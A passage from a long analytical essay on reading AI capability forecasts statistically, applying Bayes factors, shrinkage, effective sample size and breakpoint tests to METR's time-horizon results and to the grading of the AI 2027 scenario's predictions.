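weight = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (measured value − old estimate)

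The noise variance covers everything that could make the measured speed differ from the true one, including scatter. The weight is 0.5² / (0.5² + 1.43²), or 11%. The new estimate is 1.71 + 0.11 × (4.1 − 1.71), or 1.97 doublings a year, so the doubling time falls from 7 months to about 6.1. If Sonnet's score is as uncertain as GPT-5's, the weight is 6% and the doubling time falls only to 6.5 months.

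Engineers call this weight the Kalman gain and use it to track moving objects with imperfect sensors. The more accurate the sensor is compared with the tracker's prediction of where the object should be, the more weight the sensor's reading gets.

The updated forecast therefore depends heavily on the prior. A second forecaster who also starts from seven months but is far less sure of it, with a standard deviation of 1.5, gives the result a weight of 53% and ends up at about 4 months. The two forecasters agree on GPT-5's score and how noisy it is, but they disagree about how much the earlier evidence had settled, and the new score can't resolve that. A commenter under *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* similarly warned that, with only one data point per task in METR's public data, the results would be "very prior-driven".

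The two calculations roughly agree. With only two speeds allowed, the average speed rises from 2.10 to 2.44 doublings a year, or about 16%. In the continuous version, it rises from 1.71 to 1.97, or about 15%. The change from 30% to 56% looks much bigger than the change from 7 months to 6.1 because the probability measures movement between two fixed speeds. A forecast for a particular year usually depends on the speed itself.

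### Why one score reveals the level better than the speed

The same GPT-5 score carries much more weight in estimating how capable GPT-5 itself is. Before the test, the first forecaster would have expected a horizon of 102 minutes. Her doubt about the speed adds an error of 0.22 doublings over 164 days and scatter adds 0.4, which combine to 0.46. The test's own noise is 0.5, so the score gets a weight of 0.46² / (0.46² + 0.5²), or 46%, and her estimate of GPT-5's horizon rises from 102 minutes to about 143. In doublings, that is nearly halfway to the measured level, whereas the score moves her estimate of the speed only a ninth of the way to the measured speed.

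The difference comes from dividing by time to estimate speed. An error of 0.64 doublings in the score is still 0.64 doublings in an estimate of the level. Dividing it by a gap of less than half a year gives an error of 1.43 doublings a year in the speed, nearly as large as the speed of the seven-month trend. The same error matters much less over longer gaps. The table keeps the first forecaster's prior and changes only the time between the two models.

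| Time between models | Error in speed, first score exact (doublings a year) | Weight, first score exact | Weight, first score equally uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 days | 1.43 | 11% | 6% |
| 1 year | 0.64 | 38% | 23% |
| 2 years | 0.32 | 71% | 55% |
| 3 years | 0.21 | 85% | 73% |

*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* also argues, without the arithmetic, that METR's chart shows a trend over several years but not over shorter spans. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was plainly more capable, although the two models' confidence intervals overlap substantially. Overlap is a crude test, however, because the models share many of their errors. Waiting for a longer gap also has a drawback, because if the pace changed recently, a comparison over three years averages the new pace with the old one.

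### Adding up several results

Forecasters can multiply the Bayes factors of several results only if the errors in those results are independent. Suppose three other companies had released models on the same day as GPT-5, each also scoring 214 minutes. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is treated as an uncertain starting point, comparing each of the four models with it gives a factor of about 1.73. Multiplying the four factors gives 8.9, which would raise a probability of 30% to 79%, but the errors aren't independent because all four comparisons use the same starting score.

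But all four comparisons start from the same 60 minutes. If METR happened to rate Sonnet too low, it made all four gains look too large. Half of the variance in each comparison comes from Sonnet's score, so any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. For n results with equal errors and the same correlation r between every pair, the effective number of independent results is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

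For four results with r = 0.5, the effective number is 4 / 2.5, or 1.6. The combined factor is 1.73 raised to the power 1.6, which is 2.4, and 30% becomes 51%. The effective number would be four if r were 0 and one if r were 1. More releases that day would hardly have helped, because they could establish where the frontier stood in August but could not remove the doubt about where it stood in February. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1 / r, which is 2 here, and the combined factor approaches 3.

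Which errors count as shared depends on the question. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the human task times treated as uncertain. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Ten models with this error are therefore barely better evidence than one about whether AI has passed an eight-hour horizon, though most of the error cancels when estimating the speed of progress. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time itself.

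Scatter around the trend can also have a shared cause. If several companies adopt the same training method within a few months, their models may all land above the trend. Two numbers from the same test should also be treated as one result. METR reads GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons off a single fitted curve, so multiplying a factor from each would count the same successes and failures twice.

### Adding a third hypothesis

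A Bayes factor compares only the hypotheses the forecaster includes. *METR Time Horizons* draws three trends: doubling every seven months, doubling every three and a half months, and a temporary speed-up that slows back to seven months by the end of 2026. The GPT-5 example can also include a temporary speed-up. Suppose the forecaster keeps 70% on the seven-month trend and splits the other 30% evenly between a four-month trend that lasts and one that will soon end.

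With more than two hypotheses, she multiplies each prior by the height of its bell curve at the observed score, then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. Both fast hypotheses predicted the same score for August 2025, so both get the factor of three:

| Hypothesis | Before GPT-5 | Relative height at 214 minutes | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months throughout | 70% | 1 | 44% |
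| Four months, lasting | 15% | 3 | 28% |
| Four months, temporary | 15% | 3 | 28% |

The chance that progress was fast in 2025 is still 56%. But a forecast for 2028 depends on the chance that it stays fast, which is 28%. GPT-5's result doesn't change the odds between the lasting and temporary versions, which remain 1 to 1. Only models released after the supposed slowdown can change them. If she had considered only two hypotheses, she might have extended the fast trend to 2028 with twice the confidence the evidence justified.

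### When a result is too surprising

A bell curve assigns almost no probability to very large errors, so extreme scores move a belief too far. If METR had put GPT-5 at 16 hours in August 2025, the method above would have given a Bayes factor of 63 for the four-month trend and raised a 30% belief in it to 96%. That can't be right, because 16 hours would have been more than six times the faster trend's prediction, and a sensible person would have suspected leaked answers or a broken scoring program before accepting that trend.

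A heavy-tailed distribution allows for such mishaps. In a simple version, the test works normally 90% of the time. In the remaining 10%, something goes wrong and the score could land anywhere from about 4 minutes to 64 hours, with each doubling in that range equally likely. These numbers are again illustrative.

| GPT-5's score | Bayes factor, bell curve | Bayes factor, 10% chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
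| 214 minutes | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 5 hours 40 minutes | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| 8 hours | 15 | 2.7 |
| 16 hours | 63 | 1.0 |

GPT-5's actual score was ordinary enough that allowing for a fault makes almost no difference. At higher scores the two columns differ. Once a fault is allowed for, the factor peaks at 4.9 and then falls, because a fault explains still higher scores better than either trend does. A score of 16 hours would no longer be evidence for either speed.

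The cap on the factor depends on how often tests go wrong. With a 1% chance of a fault, the factor could reach almost 10. A forecaster should estimate this chance before seeing the score, because people are tempted to suspect a fault only when they dislike the result. After an extreme score, checking the runs for cheating or leaked answers is more useful than further calculation. If the check lowers the chance of a fault, the result should move the belief further.

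### Shrinking the score of Claude Opus 4.5

The weight formula can also correct a single model's score by pulling it towards what other evidence suggests, a correction statisticians call shrinkage. METR's two measurements of Claude Opus 4.5 allow a rough test of this, because people argued about the first result before the second existed.

*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reproduces METR's announcement of the first estimate, 289 minutes. METR was already using outside evidence, namely its staff's experience with the model and the model's benchmark scores. It discounted the upper end of its interval, writing that it would be surprised by a true horizon above 20 hours, roughly where the interval ended, but did not change its central estimate.

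A LessWrong commenter wanted to discount the central estimate too. The commenter measured how fast Anthropic's Sonnet models had improved between versions 4 and 4.5, assumed that the larger Opus models improved at the same rate, and calculated how far ahead of or behind schedule Opus 4.5 was on each test. It was 1.3 months ahead on the ECI and about on time on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software. On METR's own tasks, its average success rate was 2.4 months ahead, its 80% horizon was about a month behind, and its 50% horizon was 4.5 months ahead. Because the 50% horizon was much further ahead than the other measures, the commenter put the realistic horizon at 190 to 210 minutes.

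That estimate gives METR's 289 minutes almost no weight, which is less than the formula supports. Suppose other benchmarks predict a time horizon of 200 minutes, accurate to within half a doubling. The noise on METR's first measurement was 0.90 doublings, so its weight is 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.90²), or 24%, and the combined estimate is about 220 minutes. This result still depends heavily on the half-doubling, which is a guess. Two of the commenter's five comparisons also came from the same test runs as the disputed score, so they were not outside evidence.

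In January 2026, METR measured Opus 4.5 again on its revised tasks and got 320 minutes. The original estimate of 289 was much closer to that than 220 or 200, so shrinkage seems to have failed.

However, the second measurement reused most of the first one's tasks, so it was not an independent check. METR added 73 tasks to the original 170 and removed 15, so 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set came from the old one, some with revisions. If the old tasks happened to suit Opus 4.5, much of that advantage carried over. The new score is also uncertain. Its interval, from 170 to 729 minutes, includes the commenter's whole range, and the March correction could have lowered the estimate to as little as 256 minutes. Because the new measurement is more precise than the old one and shares most of its tasks, the simplest approach is to replace the old score with the new one. With noise of 0.54 doublings,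 the new score gets a weight of 46%, and the combined estimate rises from about 220 minutes to just under 250.

The commenter also expected GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 to get high 50% horizons because of the mix of tasks in METR's set. GPT-5.2's horizon was indeed high, at roughly six hours. That result fits the commenter's explanation and a real jump in ability across the leading companies equally well.

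Shrinkage should reduce errors on average, but it can make an individual estimate worse. Even if every assumption behind the 220-minute estimate were correct, the raw score would be closer to the truth about one time in three. Checking one model therefore isn't enough to tell whether shrinkage works, even if someone knew that model's true horizon. A test would require recording raw and shrunken estimates for many models, measuring the models again on new tasks, and comparing the average errors.

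METR's January revision doesn't provide that test. It lists old and new horizons for five models from 2025. All five rose, probably in part because the same change of tasks affected them all, so they count as far fewer than five independent trials.

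## Checking whether a result that fits a prediction is a real test of it

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that by the middle of that year AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled person scores about 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% at the end of September, on a revised version of the test. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader's review of the scenario's early predictions, called them "substantially vindicated" and put the delay at roughly a month.

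One commenter objected that even a hardcore sceptic would probably not have predicted a much larger error. A sceptic in the same discussion largely agreed, writing that their technical expectations don't start to differ from the scenario's until 2027. If both sides expected a score of around 62%, the Bayes factor is close to 1, so the match gives little reason to favour either side.

People who expect powerful AI to arrive late may still expect fast progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that they may think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close such AI is. But in the forecasts Epoch examined, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, so a benchmark result can offer some evidence for one view over the other.

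How much a match counts depends on what other people predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares some of the scenario's predictions with a forecasting survey about 2025. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the survey's respondents predicted 88% by the end of the year. The year-end score was 81%. Both forecasts were too high, so the result hardly distinguishes *AI 2027* from other forecasts. Revenue was a better test. *AI 2027* predicted $18 billion a year for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion, while the survey's respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. That success is better evidence that the authors can forecast the AI business than that they can forecast AI that automates its own research.

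### Whether it matters that the prediction came first

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether predicting a result supports a theory more strongly than accommodation, which is building the theory to fit results already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who thought a theory could not predict a surprising result by luck, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later sided with Mill. He argued that a hypothesis someone proposes before seeing the data usually has other reasons behind it, and that it is stronger because of those reasons rather than its timing.

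The philosopher Patrick Maher uses a thought experiment to explain why correct predictions are persuasive. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites them correctly and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down all 100 outcomes in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last flip. The probability of guessing 99 flips correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, so the second person almost certainly has a method that works, while the first only had to remember what happened. On this view, a correct prediction is evidence that the forecaster's method is reliable, and that reliability is the reason to believe the next prediction.

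Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) argued that the danger of accommodation (fitting a hypothesis to data already known) is overfitting, which means matching a curve to the noise in the data as well as to the trend. A curve with 12 adjustable numbers can pass exactly through the 12 models in METR's original trend and still predict the thirteenth badly. A forecaster who hasn't seen the data can't overfit them, so a successful prediction is a sign that the curve captures a real trend. Timing matters only as a sign that the forecaster didn't overfit, so knowing the data in advance does little harm if the forecaster used a method that guards against overfitting.

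One way to guard against overfitting is the Akaike information criterion, which in effect subtracts one point from a curve's log-likelihood (a measure of fit) for each adjustable number. An extra number therefore improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one point. Another way is to fit the curve to part of the data and test it on the rest, as Nguyen and Fithian did when they predicted results for a fifth of METR's task families from the others. METR's straight line has only two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a slope, so fitting it after seeing 12 models leaves little room for overfitting. A superexponential curve needs at least one more adjustable number, which leaves more room.

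Deborah Mayo says a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false, whether it was proposed before or after the data came in. Suppose a teacher adds up a class's exam scores, divides by the number of students and announces the average. Her claim came from the scores, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false. By contrast, Mayo describes a study that compared many infant training practices with many later traits and found several strong correlations. With so many pairs, some correlations would probably have looked strong even if none of the practices had any effect.

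John Worrall argues that data used to set an adjustable number in a theory support that number only if the theory itself is right. If a forecaster uses two models to work out that the horizon doubles every seven months, those models support the seven-month figure only if growth is exponential. They provide no evidence that it is exponential, because an exponential curve can be drawn through any two rising points. The third model is the first whose result could fall off the curve and so count against exponential growth.

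### The April 2025 exchange and the summer that followed

Soon after *AI 2027* came out, a reader asked Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, about METR's chart. Kokotajlo replied that the chart had not influenced the group's timelines, because the group had formed its views and mostly finished writing before METR published it. He said the group's forecast gave probability to both exponential and superexponential growth, and that new data points were already above the exponential trend. When the reader asked whether he now expected AGI sooner, he said he would wait until the summer. If the trend was already accelerating, that would be clear by then and his timelines would shorten.

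The new points were evidence against the seven-month trend, but a faster steady trend would explain them just as well as a superexponential one. Because Lifland and Jurkovic had given the two curves similar probabilities, a high score could only shift probability between the curves. It could not confirm their forecast as a whole.

GPT-5 was released in August. The table shows the time horizon it would have had on each of four trends. The starting points are Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon on the task set METR used at the time and the 15 minutes that Lifland and Jurkovic took as its 80% horizon.

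| Trend from February 2025 | GPT-5's 50% horizon | GPT-5's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, doubling every 7 months | 95 min | 26 min |
| Steady, doubling every 4.5 months | 128 min | 34 min |
| Superexponential, first doubling 4.5 months, each 10% shorter | 130 min | 35 min |
| Steady, doubling every 4 months | 142 min | 38 min |
| METR's measurement in August 2025 | 138 min | 25 min |

GPT-5's result fell among the fast trends at 50% reliability and on the slow trend at 80%, so a supporter of either could have found a match by choosing the success rate after seeing the results. The superexponential curve and the steady trend with the same first doubling time were only a minute or two apart that summer, too close for any score to distinguish them.

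It also could not have been a severe test of speed. Suppose a forecaster had agreed in advance to count any 50% horizon above 117 minutes, halfway between the seven-month and four-month predictions on the log scale, as a success for the faster trend. Given the spread of 0.64 doublings from the earlier GPT-5 calculation, a model on the slower trend would have passed about a third of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require a threshold of 198 minutes, which a model on the four-month trend would miss about three times in four. GPT-5 passed the first test and failed the second. With two years between the models, a test that a model on the slower trend would pass only 5% of the time would pass a model on the four-month trend 99% of the time.

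Kokotajlo committed to a date and a direction before the results came in, which most people in the dispute did not do. But he didn't name a success rate, a model or a score that would count as acceleration. AI Futures Project later reported that its authors' timelines had lengthened during 2025.

### The law of small numbers

A handful of points looks convincing partly because people expect small samples to resemble the whole. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this in a 1971 paper, reprinted in a later collection as Tversky and Kahneman (1982), *Belief in the law of small numbers*. They gave a questionnaire to psychologists at two professional meetings. One question described a hypothetical experiment on 20 people that had supported the researcher's theory with a result just past the usual threshold for significance (z = 2.23, where 1.96 is the cutoff). The psychologists were asked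 to estimate the probability that a further 10 people, tested separately, would also give a significant result on a more lenient one-sided test.

Tversky and Kahneman asked psychologists to suppose that an experiment on 20 people had given a significant result (z = 2.23), and to estimate the chance that a new group of 10 would also give one on a one-sided test. The median answer was 85%, but the right answer is a little under half. Even if the true effect is exactly as large as the first result, the expected z for the smaller group is 2.23 × √(10/20), or 1.58, which is below the one-sided cutoff of 1.645. The respondents knew statistics professionally, but they expected 10 people to resemble the population almost perfectly. Tversky and Kahneman called this belief the law of small numbers, because the law of large numbers applies only to large samples. They warned that researchers who hold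 it trust early trends too much and look for a cause behind every unexpected result, when chance would explain it.

*Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) reports the same tendency in experiments that paid people for accuracy. Participants overestimated how often short runs of coin flips come out balanced between heads and tails. In large samples, they underestimated how close the share of heads would be to half. On METR's chart, the first error leads people to read too much into three or four models, and the second leads them to trust a long series of models too little.

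The same belief can mislead a sceptic. If several models' results fit a faster trend and the next model's score falls on the old trend line, that single score is weak evidence that the speed-up has ended.

### Choices that can manufacture a match

The start date is the most obvious choice. The table uses the doubling times from METR's January 2026 revision to extend each trend for a year from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

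| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

Someone who can choose among the three trends after seeing the result can describe almost anything between 19 and 92 hours as on trend. Slopes fitted to shorter periods are also more affected by noise. If the true doubling time is seven months, and a forecaster fits a trend to six models spaced evenly over a year, each varying around the true trend with a standard deviation of 0.64 doublings, the fitted slope has a standard error of 0.77 doublings a year. The doubling time will then appear to be five months or less about 18% of the time by chance alone. A forecaster who can pick the fastest of three separate years will get an estimate that short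 46% of the time.

How close a result comes to a prediction also depends on which score is used. The *AI 2027* authors took 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, as the best SWE-bench Verified score of mid-2025, and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* credited the same model with 80%, using results that allowed it several parallel attempts. From the scenario's starting point of 72%, the first score covers about a fifth of the predicted rise to 85%, and the second about three fifths. *Checking in on AI-2027* also compared the OSWorld prediction with scores on a revised test, OSWorld-Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the old version and 36% on the new one, but OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%, so it's unclear whether the switch made the prediction look more or less accurate.

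Whether a result meets a prediction can also depend on what counts as a frontier model. The review's best OSWorld-Verified score was 70%, above the 65% target, but it came from a program built around GPT-5 that made ten attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own scored 62%, which is below the target. Counting only record-setting models biases the results upward, because a model that got lucky on the test is more likely to set a record. If two equally capable models come out together and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the higher score will overstate their ability by 0.28 doublings on average. With four models, the average overstatement is 0.51 doublings. The record can therefore rise a little faster than ability when companies release models more often.

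A forecaster also decides when to stop looking. Suppose she checks each new model and announces a speed-up as soon as one lands at least a standard deviation above the trend. If the trend is steady, each model has a 16% chance of landing that high, and there is a 65% chance that at least one of the next six will. She can also choose how to judge a missed deadline. If a model reaches an August target in early October, she can call it a near hit or, as one commenter calculated from the April publication date, progress at least a quarter slower than predicted.

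People can make any of these choices honestly, and most have a reasonable defence, so it helps to make them before seeing the score. A usable prediction specifies the model or the date, the task set, the success rate and the result that each side would count against its own view.

### Why a breakpoint found in the data needs a stricter test

METR's 89-day figure raises the more formal question of whether the trend changed speed around the start of 2024. Economists have the same problem when they test whether an economy's growth changed after some event. The usual method, the Chow test, splits the data at a chosen date, fits each part separately and checks whether the two fits differ by more than chance would produce.

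Hansen (1992) explains why researchers can't choose the date of a suspected break by looking at the data. If they plot the series and run the usual test at the point where it seems to bend, the test will find breaks that never happened. Choosing a famous event doesn't necessarily solve this. Researchers believe the 1974 oil shock slowed growth because growth slowed afterwards, so choosing 1974 also uses the data. AI forecasters face a similar problem if they choose the start of "reasoning" training, which became prominent because the models that had it did well.

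One valid option is to test every possible date, take the largest difference and compare it with a higher cutoff. Standard theory doesn't provide that cutoff, because it doesn't cover a quantity that exists only if the hypothesis is true, and there is no break date unless there is a break. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out the distribution for this case, and Andrews (2003) published corrected cutoffs. If one number, such as the slope, may have changed on a date fixed in advance, the test statistic must exceed 3.79 to be significant at the 5% level. If the researcher searches for the date across the middle 70% of the data, it must exceed 8.68. The statistic is roughly the square of the change measured in standard errors, so searching for the date raises the required change from about 1.9 standard errors to about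 2.9.

Someone who searches for a break and then applies the ordinary cutoff will report false breaks far more than 5% of the time. Even a cutoff of 7.12 gives false breaks 10% of the time. These exact numbers don't apply to METR's chart, because they come from theory for long series without a built-in trend, and METR has at most a few dozen models on a line that rises throughout. But searching makes false breaks more likely there too.

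In March 2025, METR cautiously suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this was pretty speculative because only six data points supported it. By the calculation above, six models on a steady seven-month trend would look like a five-month trend fairly often, so it was right to give the suggestion little weight at the time.

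The suggestion of a faster trend nevertheless held up. Once METR had written it down, results from every later model could be used to test it, with no need to give them less weight for having searched the data for a pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was 60 minutes on the revised tasks. The seven-month doubling time predicted a horizon of 146 minutes for Opus 4.5, and a doubling time of three to five months predicted 209 to 480 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes, with an interval that excludes 146. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives some further support, since it also began rising roughly twice as fast in early 2024.

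The support is weaker at 80% reliability. A commenter under *METR Time Horizons* saw stagnation after GPT-4 on the 80% chart, then a burst of rapid improvement, then a return to the earlier slope after o3, though from a higher level. Others suspected, as did some METR staff, that noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons, because the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was growing. The later data therefore confirmed that horizons grew faster than the old trend for a while, but didn't show how long the faster pace would last.

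### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project scored the pace of each measurable prediction the scenario made for 2025. A score of 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, the group estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

That number depends on how they averaged the predictions. They combined the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, then averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less central. That reason is sensible, but reporting 84% would also have been reasonable.

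METR's 80% time horizon received two scores because it was compared with two curves. It rose at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory among those in the group's April 2025 model that were consistent with the scenario's dates. It rose at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published on its chart, which contained an error. Readers who remember the original chart will therefore conclude that AI fell well behind the forecast, even though it was on time by the corrected trajectory.

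One low score partly reflects a mistaken starting point. *AI 2027* estimated how much AI speeds up AI software research. The authors lowered their estimate for early 2025 after a controlled trial by METR found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down. AI Futures Project told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Measured against that original estimate, AI appears to have made almost no progress in a year, but the authors think it made significant progress from a lower base.

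In a later update, in 2026, the group put the pace at roughly 70 to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. The two grades cover different predictions, though progress may also have moved somewhat closer to the predicted pace. The update dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Its worst score was for public awareness of AI. In the discussion afterward, one of the authors suggested that perhaps they should have excluded that category, since public awareness doesn't make AI advance faster or slower. The argument is sound, but someone could have made it before the score was known, and excluding the category now would raise the average and bring the forecast dates forward.

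The authors turn a pace score into a forecast by stretching the scenario's calendar. In *AI 2027*, the period from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by the pace score of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they move the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

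The division assumes that the scenario has the right shape and is wrong only about speed, and the score can't be used to check that assumption. Any progress on a metric produces some pace score, including progress that is about to level off. A score near 100% would have counted against forecasts that AI would stall in 2025, and one near 0% against *AI 2027*. A score of 65% is compatible with both a slightly delayed *AI 2027* and forecasts that put automated coding well into the 2030s.

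The qualitative predictions have the same limitation. The authors judged most of them to be on pace but admit that some were easy. For example, the scenario's description of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario was published, so that prediction couldn't have failed.

The scenario's most disputed claim is that AI will speed up AI research enough to make progress feed on itself. Very little of that effect was supposed to appear in 2025, so the scenario's predictions for 2026 are a better test of the claim. They have AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. The time horizon is a less useful check because the group's models give different results for the same scenario. At the scenario's pace, the original model predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, and the newer one predicts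 about a year. Those are roughly four doublings apart, so a three-week horizon would be on schedule by the original model and far behind by the newer one.

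## Separating how fast a trend is from what shape it has

The AI Futures Project's pace scores assume the shape of the *AI 2027* scenario and measure only how fast AI has moved along it. To test the shape, a forecaster has to find out whether the speed is changing. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the speed is the slope of the line through the models, and a change in speed appears as a bend in the line, which is much harder to measure than the slope.

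### Why a bend is harder to measure

One way to measure a bend is to add a squared term to the equation of a straight line:

doublings = a + b × t + c × t²

Here t is time in years from the middle of the period. The speed at the midpoint is b doublings a year, and it rises by 2c every year. The coefficient c is zero if growth is steadily exponential, positive if it is superexponential, and negative if it is levelling off.

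Suppose n models come out at even intervals over T years, and each lands above or below the trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of s doublings. The standard errors are then roughly:

standard error of the speed b = 3.5 × s / (T × √n)

standard error of the bend c = 13.4 × s / (T² × √n)

The second formula has T squared because the effect of a bend grows with the square of the period, whereas the gap between two trends with different speeds grows in proportion to time. A trend that is speeding up sags below a straight line drawn between its two ends, by cT²/4 at the middle. This sag is tiny over a short period, but doubling the period makes it four times as deep.

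Spreading the same number of models over twice the span halves the error in the estimated speed of the trend and cuts the error in its bend to a quarter. Companies would release about twice as many models in twice the time, so the two errors would shrink by factors of about 2.8 and 5.7. Adding models within the same span helps much less, because halving either error takes four times as many.

In the earlier example of six models in one year with a spread of 0.64 doublings, the estimated speed has a standard error of 0.77 doublings a year. (The rough formula gives 0.9 because there are so few models.) The standard error of c is 2.6, so the change in speed over the year, 2c, has a standard error of 5.2 doublings a year, which is three times the speed of the seven-month trend. A year of results like these gives some information about how fast AI is improving, but almost none about whether the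 pace is rising or falling.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A steady trend could easily produce this apparent acceleration. In doublings a year, the speeds are 1.7, 2.0 and 2.7, a rise of about 0.7 between 2024 and 2025. If each year's speed has a standard error of 0.77, the difference between two years has a standard error of about 1.1, which is larger than the rise itself. Greenblatt concluded only that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

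### A steady trend against one that keeps speeding up

A good test is to compare Lifland and Jurkovic's superexponential curve with a steady trend that doubles every 4.5 months. The curve's first doubling also takes 4.5 months, but each later one is 10% shorter than the one before. Its first k doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) months in total, so after t months it has completed log(1 − t/45) / log(0.9) doublings.

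| Months from the start | Doublings, steady | Doublings, speeding up | Gap | Bayes factor for a score exactly on the faster curve | Largest gap if the steady trend may be refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.67 | 2.94 | 0.28 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 18 | 4.00 | 4.85 | 0.85 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 24 | 5.33 | 7.23 | 1.90 | 82 | 0.7 |

The Bayes factors assume a spread of 0.64 doublings and an exact starting point. A model that landed exactly on the superexponential curve would provide almost no evidence for that curve after one year, but would seem to provide overwhelming evidence after two.

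Most of the factor of 82 is evidence about speed. It counts against a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, but someone who expects steady growth doesn't have to defend that figure. They can respond to the same score by saying that the doubling time was 3.3 months all along. That steady trend passes through both ends of the superexponential curve, so the final score gives a factor of 1 between the two. The curves differ only in between, by at most 0.7 doublings over two years and 0.1 over one, so a forecaster has to rely on models released in the middle of the period to tell them apart.

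According to the formula for c, about 1,400 models would have to come out in one year, or about 40 over two years, for the expected bend to be twice its standard error. With three years of data, a handful would be enough. Distinguishing a seven-month doubling time from a four-month one by the same standard takes only about 12 models in one year.

If the starting horizon is one hour, the steady trend reaches 16 hours after 18 months and the superexponential curve reaches 29. Both are at or above the 16-hour limit of METR's 2026 task set, so the two curves separate just where its measurements stop being usable. Anyone who waits two years for the bend to show would need good measurements of very capable models to see it, and would have only 21 months left before the superexponential curve becomes infinite.

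### Four curves through METR's data

The same problem appears in METR's real results. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the results for models up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Moss used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks, and fitted the trend in the same step. In this setup, a task's difficulty depends on its length plus a random term, because tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty.

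The curves describe how ability changes with release date. A straight line in ability corresponds to an exponentially growing horizon. The quadratic curve accelerates, the power law can either accelerate or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland estimates that an automated coder would need a horizon of 125 years.

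| Curve for ability | Adjustable numbers | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

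Moss scored the curves on how well they predicted results left out of the fit. The four scores were within about six points of each other, and the predicted success rates were almost equally accurate, so Moss treats the curves as tied. But the straight line and the quadratic differ by 10 months on the first threshold and by 31 months on the second. Moss points out that the intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human task times as exact. A harder test would fit each curve without the newest models and then check how well it predicts their results, since forecasters need the curve to predict newer models.

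The power law could have bent in either direction, so its superexponential fit is mild evidence of acceleration. But a trend that sped up once, around 2024, and then kept its new pace would also make a fitted smooth curve bend upward. Moss did not fit a line with a breakpoint, which would have allowed for a single speedup.

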